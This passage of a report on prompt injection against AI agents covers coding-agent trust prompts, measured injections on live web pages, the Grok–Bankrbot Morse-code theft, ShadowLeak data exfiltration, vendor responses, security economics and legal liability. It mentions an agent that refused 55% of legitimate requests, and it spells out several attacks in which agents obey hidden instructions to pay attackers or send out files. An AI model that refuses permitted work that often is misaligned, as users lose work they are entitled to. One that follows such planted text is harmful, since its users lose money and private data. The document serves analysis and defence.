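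The four prompts give different amounts of warning. The prompt in Google's Gemini CLI names the helper programs, Cursor's mentions them in general terms, and GitHub Copilot's does not mention them. Claude Code's asks whether the user created the project or trusts it. An earlier version warned that the project could run code and let the user trust the folder with the helpers disabled, but Anthropic removed that option. When Claude Code runs automatically on a server to check proposed changes to a project, no prompt appears, so an outsider can propose a change that starts a program with access to the server's passwords.

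Anthropic's own evidence also weakens the case for relying on a prompt, since the paid testers in its study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. VS Code and Claude Desktop already tried to confine the page to its project folder, which would have little point if trusting a folder meant giving the page access to the whole disk. It is reasonable to treat the flaw as less urgent because of the trust prompt, but the flaw should still be fixed.

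Anthropic may not have been applying a settled rule. It declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. If both reports described the same flaw, the outcome depended on something other than the trust prompt.

Some people also use coding agents because they do not yet know whether to trust a project. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex that works when a user asks them to check an outside software library for security problems. The attacker spreads instructions through the library's source code. The attack needs no special configuration. It works with Claude Code in auto mode or Codex in auto-review, the equivalent mode. A prompt asking the user whether she trusts the library would not help her, because she is using the agent to find out whether she should.

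### Attacks in use

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published the broadest measurements of planted text so far. Google searched an archive of the public web that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, and Forcepoint looked for known phrases on live sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises both. Much of what they found was harmless, such as a request that AI agents write like a bird. The malicious text included attempts to manipulate search results, steal passwords and delete files. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money.

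Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the count would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but two readings are too few to establish a trend, and the number of injections can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

Real attacks are also hard to count. Google reports that most of the injections it detected were examples in research papers, blog posts and articles about injection. It left out social media, where people have also seen injections, and its archive contains no private email, which is how the bookkeeping firm's poisoned invoice would arrive. The count could therefore miss the most dangerous attacks.

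Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its conclusion that attackers had not yet used them on a large scale. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tools.

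The security company Zscaler later found live sites built to take money from agents. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that offered a fake software library. The site hid instructions outside the visible page for agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ETH, a few dollars in cryptocurrency, along with the code to do it. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the sum small to stay within agents' spending limits. A $2,000 monthly cap, like the one suggested earlier for the bookkeeping firm, would limit the total lost but would not stop such a payment.

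Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a payment tool, using 26 different models. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so nobody has shown that the attack took money from a victim.

An injection can also come from a company that the user has good reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for his AI agent. The messages requested his login name, email address, internet address and code repository, as well as the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which his queries required.

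Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It described them as a measure against suspected automated abuse, which the developer's agent had triggered by making frequent requests, and said it would no longer use prompts for this purpose. That explanation is incomplete, because the developer got the same response to a single request. He sent no data, there is no evidence that any other agent did, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. A rule that the agent should read messages only from known suppliers would not have helped him, because the messages came from his real supplier over a properly authenticated connection.

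### Documented losses

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth about $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, and a service called Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, moves money when it reads a command from the wallet's X account. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker asked Grok to translate some Morse code and pass the result on to Bankrbot. The decoded text was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens to his address. Grok posted it publicly, and Bankrbot made the transfer.

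Attack of the Fanboy places this attack between direct and indirect injection. The attacker made an ordinary request to Grok as its user, but Bankrbot received the planted text through Grok's output and treated it as a command from the wallet's owner. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment with three connected agents.

Bankr could have prevented the theft. It had previously blocked commands from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of theft, but the latest version of its agent lacked the block, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian news report. Bankr restored the block afterwards. A Bankr developer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that the attacker might keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

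The case proves that a thief can take substantial sums by hijacking an agent. But it is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary business, because Bankrbot took orders from public posts and made an irreversible payment without asking anyone for approval.

Thieves can also steal business payments without hijacking the victim's agent. In November 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of unauthorised payments at banks and payment companies. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that attackers using AI tools altered business records or approval arrangements, and the companies' normal systems then made the payments. Another Indian agency put the unauthorised transactions in a related wave of attacks at tens of millions of rupees. Nothing in CERT-In's warning suggests that the victims were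 running hijacked agents.

Headlines about "AI attacks" on payments are therefore often unrelated to prompt injection. The method still matters to the bookkeeping firm, because a list of approved accounts protects the firm only as long as a thief cannot edit the list.

### Thefts that nobody records

The shortage of documented losses is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a hijacked agent can send data out without leaving any trace on the victim's systems. ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used hidden text in an email to make the agent search the user's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor her employer's security software would necessarily have detected it.

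A theft of money is harder to miss, but the victim may not identify the cause. When the supplier asks for its $40,000, the bookkeeping firm will see a payment to the wrong account and probably conclude that someone sent it a fraudulent invoice. Somebody would have to find the white text in the attachment or go through the agent's logs to learn that the agent had followed an instruction. A firm that has lost only its own money generally has no duty to tell the public. Even when CERT-In, a government agency, confirmed the payments in the Indian cases, it did not reveal who had lost money or how much.

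If one hijacking in 50 were ever identified and published, the chance that none of 20 thefts by hijacked agents became public would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the public record does not give a useful upper limit on the number of thefts.

But poor records are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Google searched for the planted text itself, without relying on victims' reports, and found little that was sophisticated. Attackers may still find ordinary fraud easier. That would change as more agents become able to make payments.

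### How vendors handle reports

Vendors can reasonably object that a long list of flaws proves little about how careful they are. Companies that invite researchers to examine their products will hear of more flaws, and nobody expects the flaws to run out. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from. On that view, how a vendor responds to a reported flaw is a fairer test of its care than whether the flaw existed.

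| Product and flaw | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, data hidden in a link | February 2024 | Fixed July 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | Fixed May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | June 2025 | Fixed early August 2025 |
| Cursor, hidden command | 10 September 2026 | Fixed 1 October 2026, no reply to the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot, false address | Not yet reported by Forever | Fixed 13 October 2026 |
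| Codex, file reading | 27 July 2026 | No fix and no reply by 29 October 2026 |
| VS Code, file reading | 2026 | Declined, no fix by 29 October 2026 |

The repairs with known dates took between three weeks and about five months. There are too few cases to rank the vendors by speed, and some flaws were harder to fix than others. Whether a vendor accepts that it has a flaw to fix matters more than how quickly it fixes one. Microsoft repaired two serious leaks but declined another report. These decisions also affect how much researchers look for flaws, since companies that pay rewards generally pay only for reports they accept.

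Perplexity has changed its position under public pressure. In October 2025, the security company LayerX showed that a prompt hidden in a link could make Perplexity's browser, Comet, send out data from connected services. *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article on browser agents, reports that Perplexity at first saw no security impact. The next month, researchers disclosed that a component of Comet gave system-level access to users' computers without their explicit permission, and Perplexity disabled the component without announcing it.

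In May 2026, Anthropic patched a flaw in its Chrome extension that let other extensions give Claude commands, such as to share a private file from Google Drive. But LayerX got past the patch within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode. In July, Constantin reported a related weakness found by the company Manifold Security. Claude's extension waited for a user's click before starting certain tasks but never checked that the click was real, so another extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's Gmail. Both attacks require the attacker to have an extension in the user's browser, which makes them harder to deliver than an email.

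Public vulnerability records are too uneven to compare agent products reliably. A presentation at the security conference Black Hat (2026) listed flaws that let attackers run commands through coding agents. Researchers had reported four in Claude Code and 11 across Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and VS Code's Copilot. Two of the Claude Code flaws had CVE numbers, and none of the others did.

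Researchers also used an injection to make several coding tools read sensitive files. According to The Hacker News (2025), Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie received CVE numbers for this, but GitHub Copilot and Kiro did not. Anthropic responded by adding a security warning to Claude Code. A buyer who searched the CVE catalogue would conclude that Cursor had the flaw and Copilot did not. The small firm choosing an invoice agent may find no entries for the product it is considering, and could not tell whether researchers had found nothing, never looked, or reported a flaw that the vendor declined to recognise.

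## Whether companies invest too little in agent security

A company underinvests in agent security if it spends less than the amount that would minimise the total cost to everyone affected, inside or outside the company, counting both the spending and the harm. A list of flaws is not enough to establish this, because a vendor that leaves a reported flaw unfixed for months may be careless, or its engineers may have had more urgent work. Underinvestment is likely where the harm falls on outsiders, such as a customer whose records leak, but it is much harder to show in the largest developers' work on their own models.

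The argument that companies underinvest has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Part of the loss from a hijacked agent falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it.
2. Buyers cannot judge how secure an agent is, so they won't pay extra for a safer one.
3. Companies gain by releasing products before they have secured them.
4. Companies therefore spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

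Companies will invest too little in agent security if failures harm others and nothing offsets that harm. Buyers' ignorance and the rewards for early release make the shortfall larger and help explain why the market does not correct it.

### How much a company should spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) model a company deciding how much to spend on protecting its information. Spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

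Suppose a vendor sells an agent that pays invoices for many firms. With no extra spending on security, there is a 10% chance each year of a breach that costs everyone affected $10 million in total. If the vendor spends *z* dollars, the chance falls to

*P*(*z*) = 0.1 / (1 + *z*/100,000).

A vendor that bears a share *s* of the loss will choose *z* to minimise its own cost, *z* + *s* × $10 million × *P*(*z*). The minimum is at

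*z* = 100,000 × (√(10*s*) − 1).

| Share of the loss the vendor bears | Vendor's spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to everyone | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $216,000 | 3.2% | $316,000 | $532,000 |
| A quarter | $58,000 | 6.3% | $632,000 | $691,000 |
| A tenth | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A vendor that bears only a quarter of the loss from a breach spends $158,000 less on security than the ideal amount, which adds $316,000 to the expected loss. One more dollar of spending would prevent about $4 of expected loss, but only $1 of that would be the vendor's own, so it has no financial reason to spend more. Even at the ideal level of spending, a 3.2% chance of a breach remains, because removing it would cost more than it is worth. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the vendor underinvested.

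The ideal spending in this example is about 22% of the $1 million that the vendor would expect to lose if it spent nothing. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of formula the best amount never exceeds about 37% of that expected loss. The limit comes from diminishing returns. In one of the families, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the chance of a breach is *v*e^(−*kz*), where *v* is the chance with no spending and *k* measures how well the money works. If the loss is *L*, the best spending as a share of the expected loss *vL* is

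ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* = *kvL*.

This share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when *y* = e. For the formula in the invoice example, the maximum is 25%.

The result assumes that the company cares only about average losses, that no loss is catastrophic, and that spending does not change how often attackers try. It also assumes that the company already has some security and can buy more in small amounts without a large initial cost. Gordon and Loeb leave open whether the limit holds for every formula with diminishing returns, and it can fail when security can only be bought in large pieces. For example, if redesigning an agent costs $900,000 and removes an expected loss of $1 million, the redesign is worthwhile at 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also did not model one investment that protects many sets of information with related risks, which is the kind a developer makes when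 its model runs inside thousands of products.

The 37% figure is easy to misuse because it is a ceiling on spending and applies to whatever loss the company counts. The vendor that bears a quarter of the loss expects to lose $250,000 if it does nothing, so the rule would cap its spending at about $92,000. Even if it spent that much, it would spend less than half of the $216,000 that would be best for everyone.

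### Losses that fall on others

The best-known evidence that liability affects security comes from cash-machine fraud. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, draws on his earlier survey of such fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud.

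The American banks also spent less on security than the European ones, but more effectively. Making companies bear the losses they can prevent may therefore change what security they buy more than how much they spend. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out other explanations, such as differences in how criminals operated, but it shows that a large security budget is poor evidence of good protection.

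Anderson also discusses computers that attackers take over and use to flood someone else's website. He suggests that an owner might pay $100 for software to protect her own computer, but not $1 to keep that computer from being used against Amazon. Hijacked agents create the same problem when they send malicious email to strangers or leak a customer's file. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) finds that private companies may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because some of the harm from attacks falls on others.

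*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that operate a user's account on a website. If users are free to send any agent they like, the agent's provider has too little incentive to make it safer, because some of the harm falls on the website and other people. Letting websites block agents at will can also discourage investment, because a site could shut out a provider that has already spent money complying with its rules. The model is theoretical and its simulations use illustrative numbers, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

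In the bookkeeping case, the $40,000 comes out of the deployer's account, so the firm has a strong reason to guard against such theft if it knows about the risk. The vendor loses nothing directly unless a court or a contract makes it pay, though it may lose a customer. The developer is even further removed from the loss. If the agent leaks a customer's data, none of the three companies suffers the main harm. So the premise is true of developers and vendors for most losses, and of deployers mainly for losses to their customers and to strangers.

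### What buyers can find out

The economist George Akerlof explained how buyers' ignorance can ruin a market. Anderson retells his argument with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car. Buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, and only bad cars sell. Similarly, a vendor that spends more to secure its invoice agent has to charge more for it, and customers who can't tell which product is more secure will buy the cheaper one.

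The argument requires the seller to know more than the buyer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows that trade can go on normally when both sides are equally uncertain. Some vendors may be as uncertain as their customers, because they buy a model from a developer and have little idea how easily it can be hijacked. Developers know more, because they have at least the results of their own unpublished tests. Agents also differ from cars in that a firm may never learn that its agent leaked data, whereas a driver soon learns that she has bought a bad car.

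A Bank of Canada paper, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), models companies whose cybersecurity spending is not visible to clients. Companies in the model can try to attract clients by signaling that they are careful, but they still spend too little. Either a minimum spending requirement or a rule that shifts losses from clients to companies corrects the shortfall.

How much buyers can learn about agents depends largely on what developers publish. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that no two had measured prompt injection the same way. The table adds what has appeared since.

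| Developer | Published by spring 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attack success rates for Opus 4.8 in four settings, with and without safeguards, and results for repeated attempts in most | The same kinds of results for Opus 5, with several competitors' models on a shared benchmark |
| OpenAI | One score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email | Results for GPT-6 Astra over 15 attempts on a later version of the shared benchmark, and an internal test |
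| Google | A claim that Gemini 3 resisted injection better, with no attack success rate | Gray Swan, not Google, supplied the Gemini 4 results described earlier |
| Meta | A test of the protective software for its Llama models, in which attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% | Anthropic, not Meta, supplied the Muse Spark result described earlier |

OpenAI's disclosures have improved the most. Its spring document gave a single score of 0.963, where 1 would mean that every attack failed. The previous model had scored 0.998, so the share of attacks that succeeded rose roughly 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not present the change as a step backwards, whereas Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessor in coding.

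Buyers still have to know which figure applies to them. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). A direct injection comes from the person typing. The bookkeeping firm is worried about text in its suppliers' emails, which would be an indirect injection, so the relevant failure rate is 2.87%, not 0.01%.

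Published scores can also put models in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how Cisco's researchers tested 15 models with both single requests and longer conversations. For more than half of the models, success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points between the two methods, and the rankings changed. Turning on one model's reasoning mode cut its failure rate in long conversations by more than 40 points, and none of the public documents the researchers reviewed mentioned such a difference. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from the finding that developers' own scores are inadequate. Its tests also involved a hostile user, not planted text. Buyers still face a similar problem, because they can't tell from a single score how an agent will behave with different settings.

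Publishing attack success rates can even count against a careful developer. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published the highest rate of any developer that spring, 31.5% in a browser without safeguards. A hasty buyer might conclude that Anthropic had the least secure model, although its competitors had published nothing comparable.

Independent testing would help, but it matters who pays for it. Anderson explains that when governments let vendors pay the laboratories that certified their products, vendors had a reason to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, which, if true, avoids the most obvious form of this problem.

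Buyers can therefore judge the security of a few leading models much better than they could at the start of 2026. They can judge finished products less well, because the best published results include safeguards that a vendor does not get automatically when it builds on the same model. Unlike a bank, a firm with one office manager cannot hire testers to examine the finished agent.

### The rewards for releasing early

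Anderson argues that companies ship insecure software because the first to win a market often keeps it. Customers learn the product, other companies build add-ons for it, and switching becomes expensive. He sums up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose add-ons attract customers, so companies tend to leave it out of a new platform and add it after they have won the market.

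This account partly fits agents. A firm that has connected an agent to its email, bank and customer database has a reason to keep using it, and tool makers support the most popular agents first. But a vendor can often replace one developer's model with another's fairly easily, so model developers may be less able than Microsoft was in the 1990s to lock in customers first and improve security later.

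Anthropic's release of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026 illustrates this pressure. VentureBeat reported in an earlier comparison of developers that PromptArmor needed only days to find a way to steal files from it. If a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential documents, a file planted in the folder would make the agent send them out through Anthropic's own web address, which the product's restrictions allowed. The attack worked even with Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic had advised users to look out for suspicious actions, but Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who are not programmers. This fits the pattern Anderson described, in which a platform leaves users to do security work that they can't do well.

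Releasing early can still be the right decision for society, because customers get a useful product sooner and the vendor learns from attacks that its own testers missed. An early release suggests underinvestment only if the vendor keeps most of the gain while others bear much of the risk. That is plausible for Cowork, where the stolen files would have belonged to customers, but one launch does not show how often early releases do more harm than good.

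### Why spending may already be adequate

Developers spend a good deal on the problem. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Post-training is the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train each of its releases since GPT-5.3. A company that expected to bear none of the losses would be unlikely to do this, so customers, reputation or fear of regulation must already give OpenAI some of the incentive that the simple model leaves out.

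Results have also improved quickly. In February 2026 computer-use tests without safeguards, attackers who made repeated attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of cases, a rate consistent with 11 of 14 scenarios. In Anthropic's July tests, attackers succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one of 14 against Opus 5. Progress in coding was less steady. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, but attackers later succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The later attacks may have been stronger.

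A rapid improvement in security is weaker evidence of adequate spending than it seems, because spending is adequate only when one more dollar would prevent no more than a dollar of harm. If a few months of work can remove most successful attacks, cheap gains were available before that work began, and the earlier products may have been underprotected. The developers' best reply is that the methods did not exist earlier. GPT-Red gives this reply some support. OpenAI built it because its older ways of finding weaknesses could not keep up with its models.

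Large customers can also raise security standards for other customers. VentureBeat reports that purchasing departments have started to ask vendors for figures on agent security, though it gives no numbers. If a bank persuades a developer to make a model harder to hijack, the bookkeeping firm benefits too, because its agent runs on the same model. But the bank won't negotiate a list of approved accounts for the bookkeeping firm's payment tool.

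Reputation also gives vendors a reason to invest in security. Akerlof points out that a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again, and that guarantees and licences also reassure buyers. This pressure is strongest on a large developer that could lose sales of many products, and weakest on an unknown vendor that sells one cheap agent. It also depends on customers finding out that the agent was at fault, since a firm that thinks it fell for an ordinary forged invoice will not blame the vendor. Anderson adds that managers often choose a big supplier even when they know its product is inferior, because nobody gets fired for it, so a strong brand may survive weak security.

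### When more money does not help

Companies invest too little in agent security only if spending more would improve it. Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in particular cases. Spending more on current models is therefore more likely to reduce the number of successful attacks than to eliminate them.

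Spending more on security may sometimes fail to make agents safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times in different words, so a company that measures its effort by the number of attacks found could spend heavily without learning much. OpenAI's results are consistent with a milder version of this problem. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. It barely improved on GPT-5.5 on the shared benchmark of indirect attacks, although GPT-6 Astra later did much better.

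Anderson gives a more general reason why defence is expensive. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1% of them, so the defender will almost certainly have missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson puts the defender's share at 10%, but his assumptions give 1%.) He names two solutions: finding one repair that removes many bugs at once, and keeping the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly.

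The bookkeeping firm can use the second method. It can't afford to search for every sentence that might fool its agent, but it can check a short list of approved accounts. Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas leads to a similar conclusion. In these formulas, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company should spend little or nothing on doing so. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk, spending is worthwhile only if an attack would succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time. An agent that obeys almost any planted instruction would be above that range, so buying a filter for it would be a waste, and the firm should take away its power to make payments instead.

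A company can therefore take too few precautions even if its security budget is large enough. The main drawback of removing a permission is the work the agent can no longer do, which can be substantial. The agent in an earlier example almost never gave money to a con artist, but it refused 55% of legitimate requests. If such caution drives the office manager back to paying invoices by hand, she loses time and may make mistakes of her own. Extra safety does not always make an agent less useful. OpenAI reports that training with GPT-Red did not change its models' general abilities or their rate of unnecessary refusals, though this is the company's own measurement.

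### Developers, vendors and deployers

The evidence for underinvestment is weakest for the leading developers. They bear little of the direct loss, but they have put large resources into the problem, published more during 2026 and reduced attack success rates. Underinvestment is more likely in work that customers can't see. A developer gains more from a better score on a well-known benchmark than from promptly fixing an obscure flaw, and some of the flaws described earlier went unrepaired for months. Underinvestment is also more likely among developers whose models do badly in outside tests and who publish no results of their own, although their customers may want a low price.

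Vendors are in a worse position. They decide what the payment tool will accept and what the confirmation box shows, so they control some of the cheapest precautions. But buyers can't easily compare these features, and most vendors are too small to attract independent testers. All three premises apply fairly strongly to vendors, and little of the evidence that companies spend enough applies to them.

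Deployers have good incentives to protect their own money but often don't know the risks. A firm that doesn't know invoices can carry hidden instructions will protect itself too little, and better information would help. It would do less for the firm's customers, because the firm can understand the risk to their records and still leave them to bear it.

Surveys of what companies spend on security can mislead about whether they invest too little. Gordon and Loeb begin with two surveys from around 2000. The Computer Security Institute, working with the FBI, found that 91% of respondents had detected a breach in the past year, with average losses of over $2 million among those that gave figures. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells security advice, concluded that companies were not meeting their security needs. Gordon and Loeb infer that many companies appear to invest too little,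 but their own model shows that losses can't establish this, because a company that spends exactly the right amount will still suffer some breaches.

Figures on what deployers spend to secure agents are scarcer. The most detailed evidence on their habits comes from a vendor, Anthropic, which found that most Claude Code users had at some point relaxed the tool's permission requests. This doesn't show that they were wrong to do so, since most of the requests were harmless and a mistake may have hurt only the users themselves.

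Underinvestment is sometimes clear without a survey. The office manager could remove the invoice agent's unneeded access to customer records in a few minutes, and doing so would protect people outside the firm. If the firm leaves the access in place, it is investing too little in security for any plausible chance of an attack.

### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful figure developers could publish would be how much their last increase in security spending reduced successful attacks. For each release, a developer could report how much money and computing power it spent on resisting prompt injection, along with the success rates of the same adaptive attackers before and after. Outsiders could then estimate whether another $1 million would prevent more than $1 million of harm. Total budgets would not show this, since the American banks had smaller losses despite spending less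 on security.

To judge whether deployers invest too little, researchers would need to know what the deployers' agents can access, which limits the deployers have set, how many planted instructions the agents encounter, what the successful ones cost, and who paid. Cross gives an average cost of $5.89 million per prompt injection breach and attributes the figure to IBM. Even if that figure is accurate, it does not show how often such breaches happen or what share of the cost fell on customers, and underinvestment depends on both.

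One way to test whether companies invest too little in agent security is to follow similar companies before and after a change in who bears the loss, such as a new law that makes some vendors refund stolen payments. If those vendors then added confirmation steps and approved-account lists that they could have offered earlier, and the savings to everyone exceeded the cost, they had been investing too little. If they changed nothing, either their precautions were already adequate or they did not believe that anyone would enforce the law. Comparing companies that spend more with companies that spend less would not work, because large companies attract more attackers and also have bigger security budgets. High spending could therefore appear to go with more breaches even if every dollar helped.

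## Who is liable under existing law

The thief who hid the line in the invoice owes the bookkeeping firm its $40,000. In the variant where he received a customer's data, he has also wronged that customer. But he has probably disappeared, so the firm and the customer would have to seek compensation from parties who did nothing dishonest. Under current American law, the firm will probably bear most of the $40,000 loss itself. The customer has a better claim, mainly against the firm, but may struggle to prove a loss that a court will compensate.

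In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. None of the AI rulings described below concerned an agent that obeyed a planted instruction, so lawyers have to argue from cases about chatbots, hiring software and a shopping browser.

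| Claim | What the claimant must show | Where the claim is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against firm | The invoice is still unpaid | The supplier's own carelessness may have helped the thief |
| Firm against its bank | The bank should not have accepted the payment order | The order came from the firm's own system |
| Firm against vendor | The vendor broke the contract or designed the agent carelessly | Disclaimers, and a loss that is purely financial |
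| Firm against developer | The developer trained or released the model carelessly | No contract, and the vendor designed the payment tool |
| Customer against firm | The firm protected the data poorly and this harmed him | Proof of harm, at least in the United States |
| Customer against vendor or developer | The company owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with | The duty itself, and proof of harm |

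### Whose act the payment was

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law on people who act for others. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes. A firm can't make that argument about an instrument, so in its dealings with the supplier and the bank, the payment probably counts as the firm's own act.

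The supplier has received nothing. Someone who sends money to the wrong account generally still owes the debt, so the firm may have to pay another $40,000. The firm has a better defence if the thief got in through the supplier's email account. In disputes over hacked email, some American courts have asked which business could more easily have prevented the fraud. The firm would blame the supplier for letting a thief into its email account, and the supplier would answer that no human bookkeeper would have obeyed a line of white text.

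Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, expects courts to apply the rules on human agents to AI agents, despite the Restatement's position. An agent has actual authority if its principal (the person it acts for) has given it permission, whether through instructions, settings or long practice. It has apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe it has permission. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly keeping the benefit.

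Suppose the hidden line had made the agent order $40,000 worth of laptops from an honest shop, for delivery to the thief. The firm never authorised the order, but the shop received it from the firm's account in the usual way. The firm probably owes the price, whether a court treats the software as an instrument or as something like an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, also supports the shop's claim, because it allows a contract made by an "electronic agent" to bind a business even if no person reviewed it. But fraud allows a victim to cancel a contract, so the operator of the website that Zscaler found, which hid instructions for agents to pay a licence fee, could not enforce the resulting contract against a victim who objected.

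Apparent authority depends on what the principal did, so an agent's compliance with a request is very little evidence of it. In *Agents of Chaos*, test agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners. A stranger who obtains money from such an agent can't treat its compliance as the owner's permission.

The instrument theory is less convincing when an attacker takes control of the agent. A tool is the instrument of whoever is using it, and the attacker was arguably the one using the agent while it followed the hidden instruction. The owner of a stolen car is not ordinarily liable for the thief's driving, though she may be if she left the keys in it. If courts accepted that comparison, a deployer's liability to strangers would depend on how carefully it had secured the agent.

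In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable, reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree. No attacker was involved, but the reasoning should also help an outsider who relied on something a hijacked agent told him. The ruling doesn't help the bookkeeping firm against its vendor, because it held the deployer liable.

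*Mobley v. Workday* is more threatening to vendors. Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and a rejected applicant claimed that it discriminated. A federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, so a vendor may be directly liable for work it does for its clients. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and the theory relies on discrimination statutes that cover employers' agents as well as employers. A customer whose data leaked could argue by analogy that the vendor took on some of the firm's duties when it took over the firm's bookkeeping, but he would need to find a duty that also extends to the vendor.

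### Recovering the payment from the bank

In the United States, a fraud victim's rights against the bank depend heavily on whether the account is personal. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. It covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not protect the bookkeeping firm's account.

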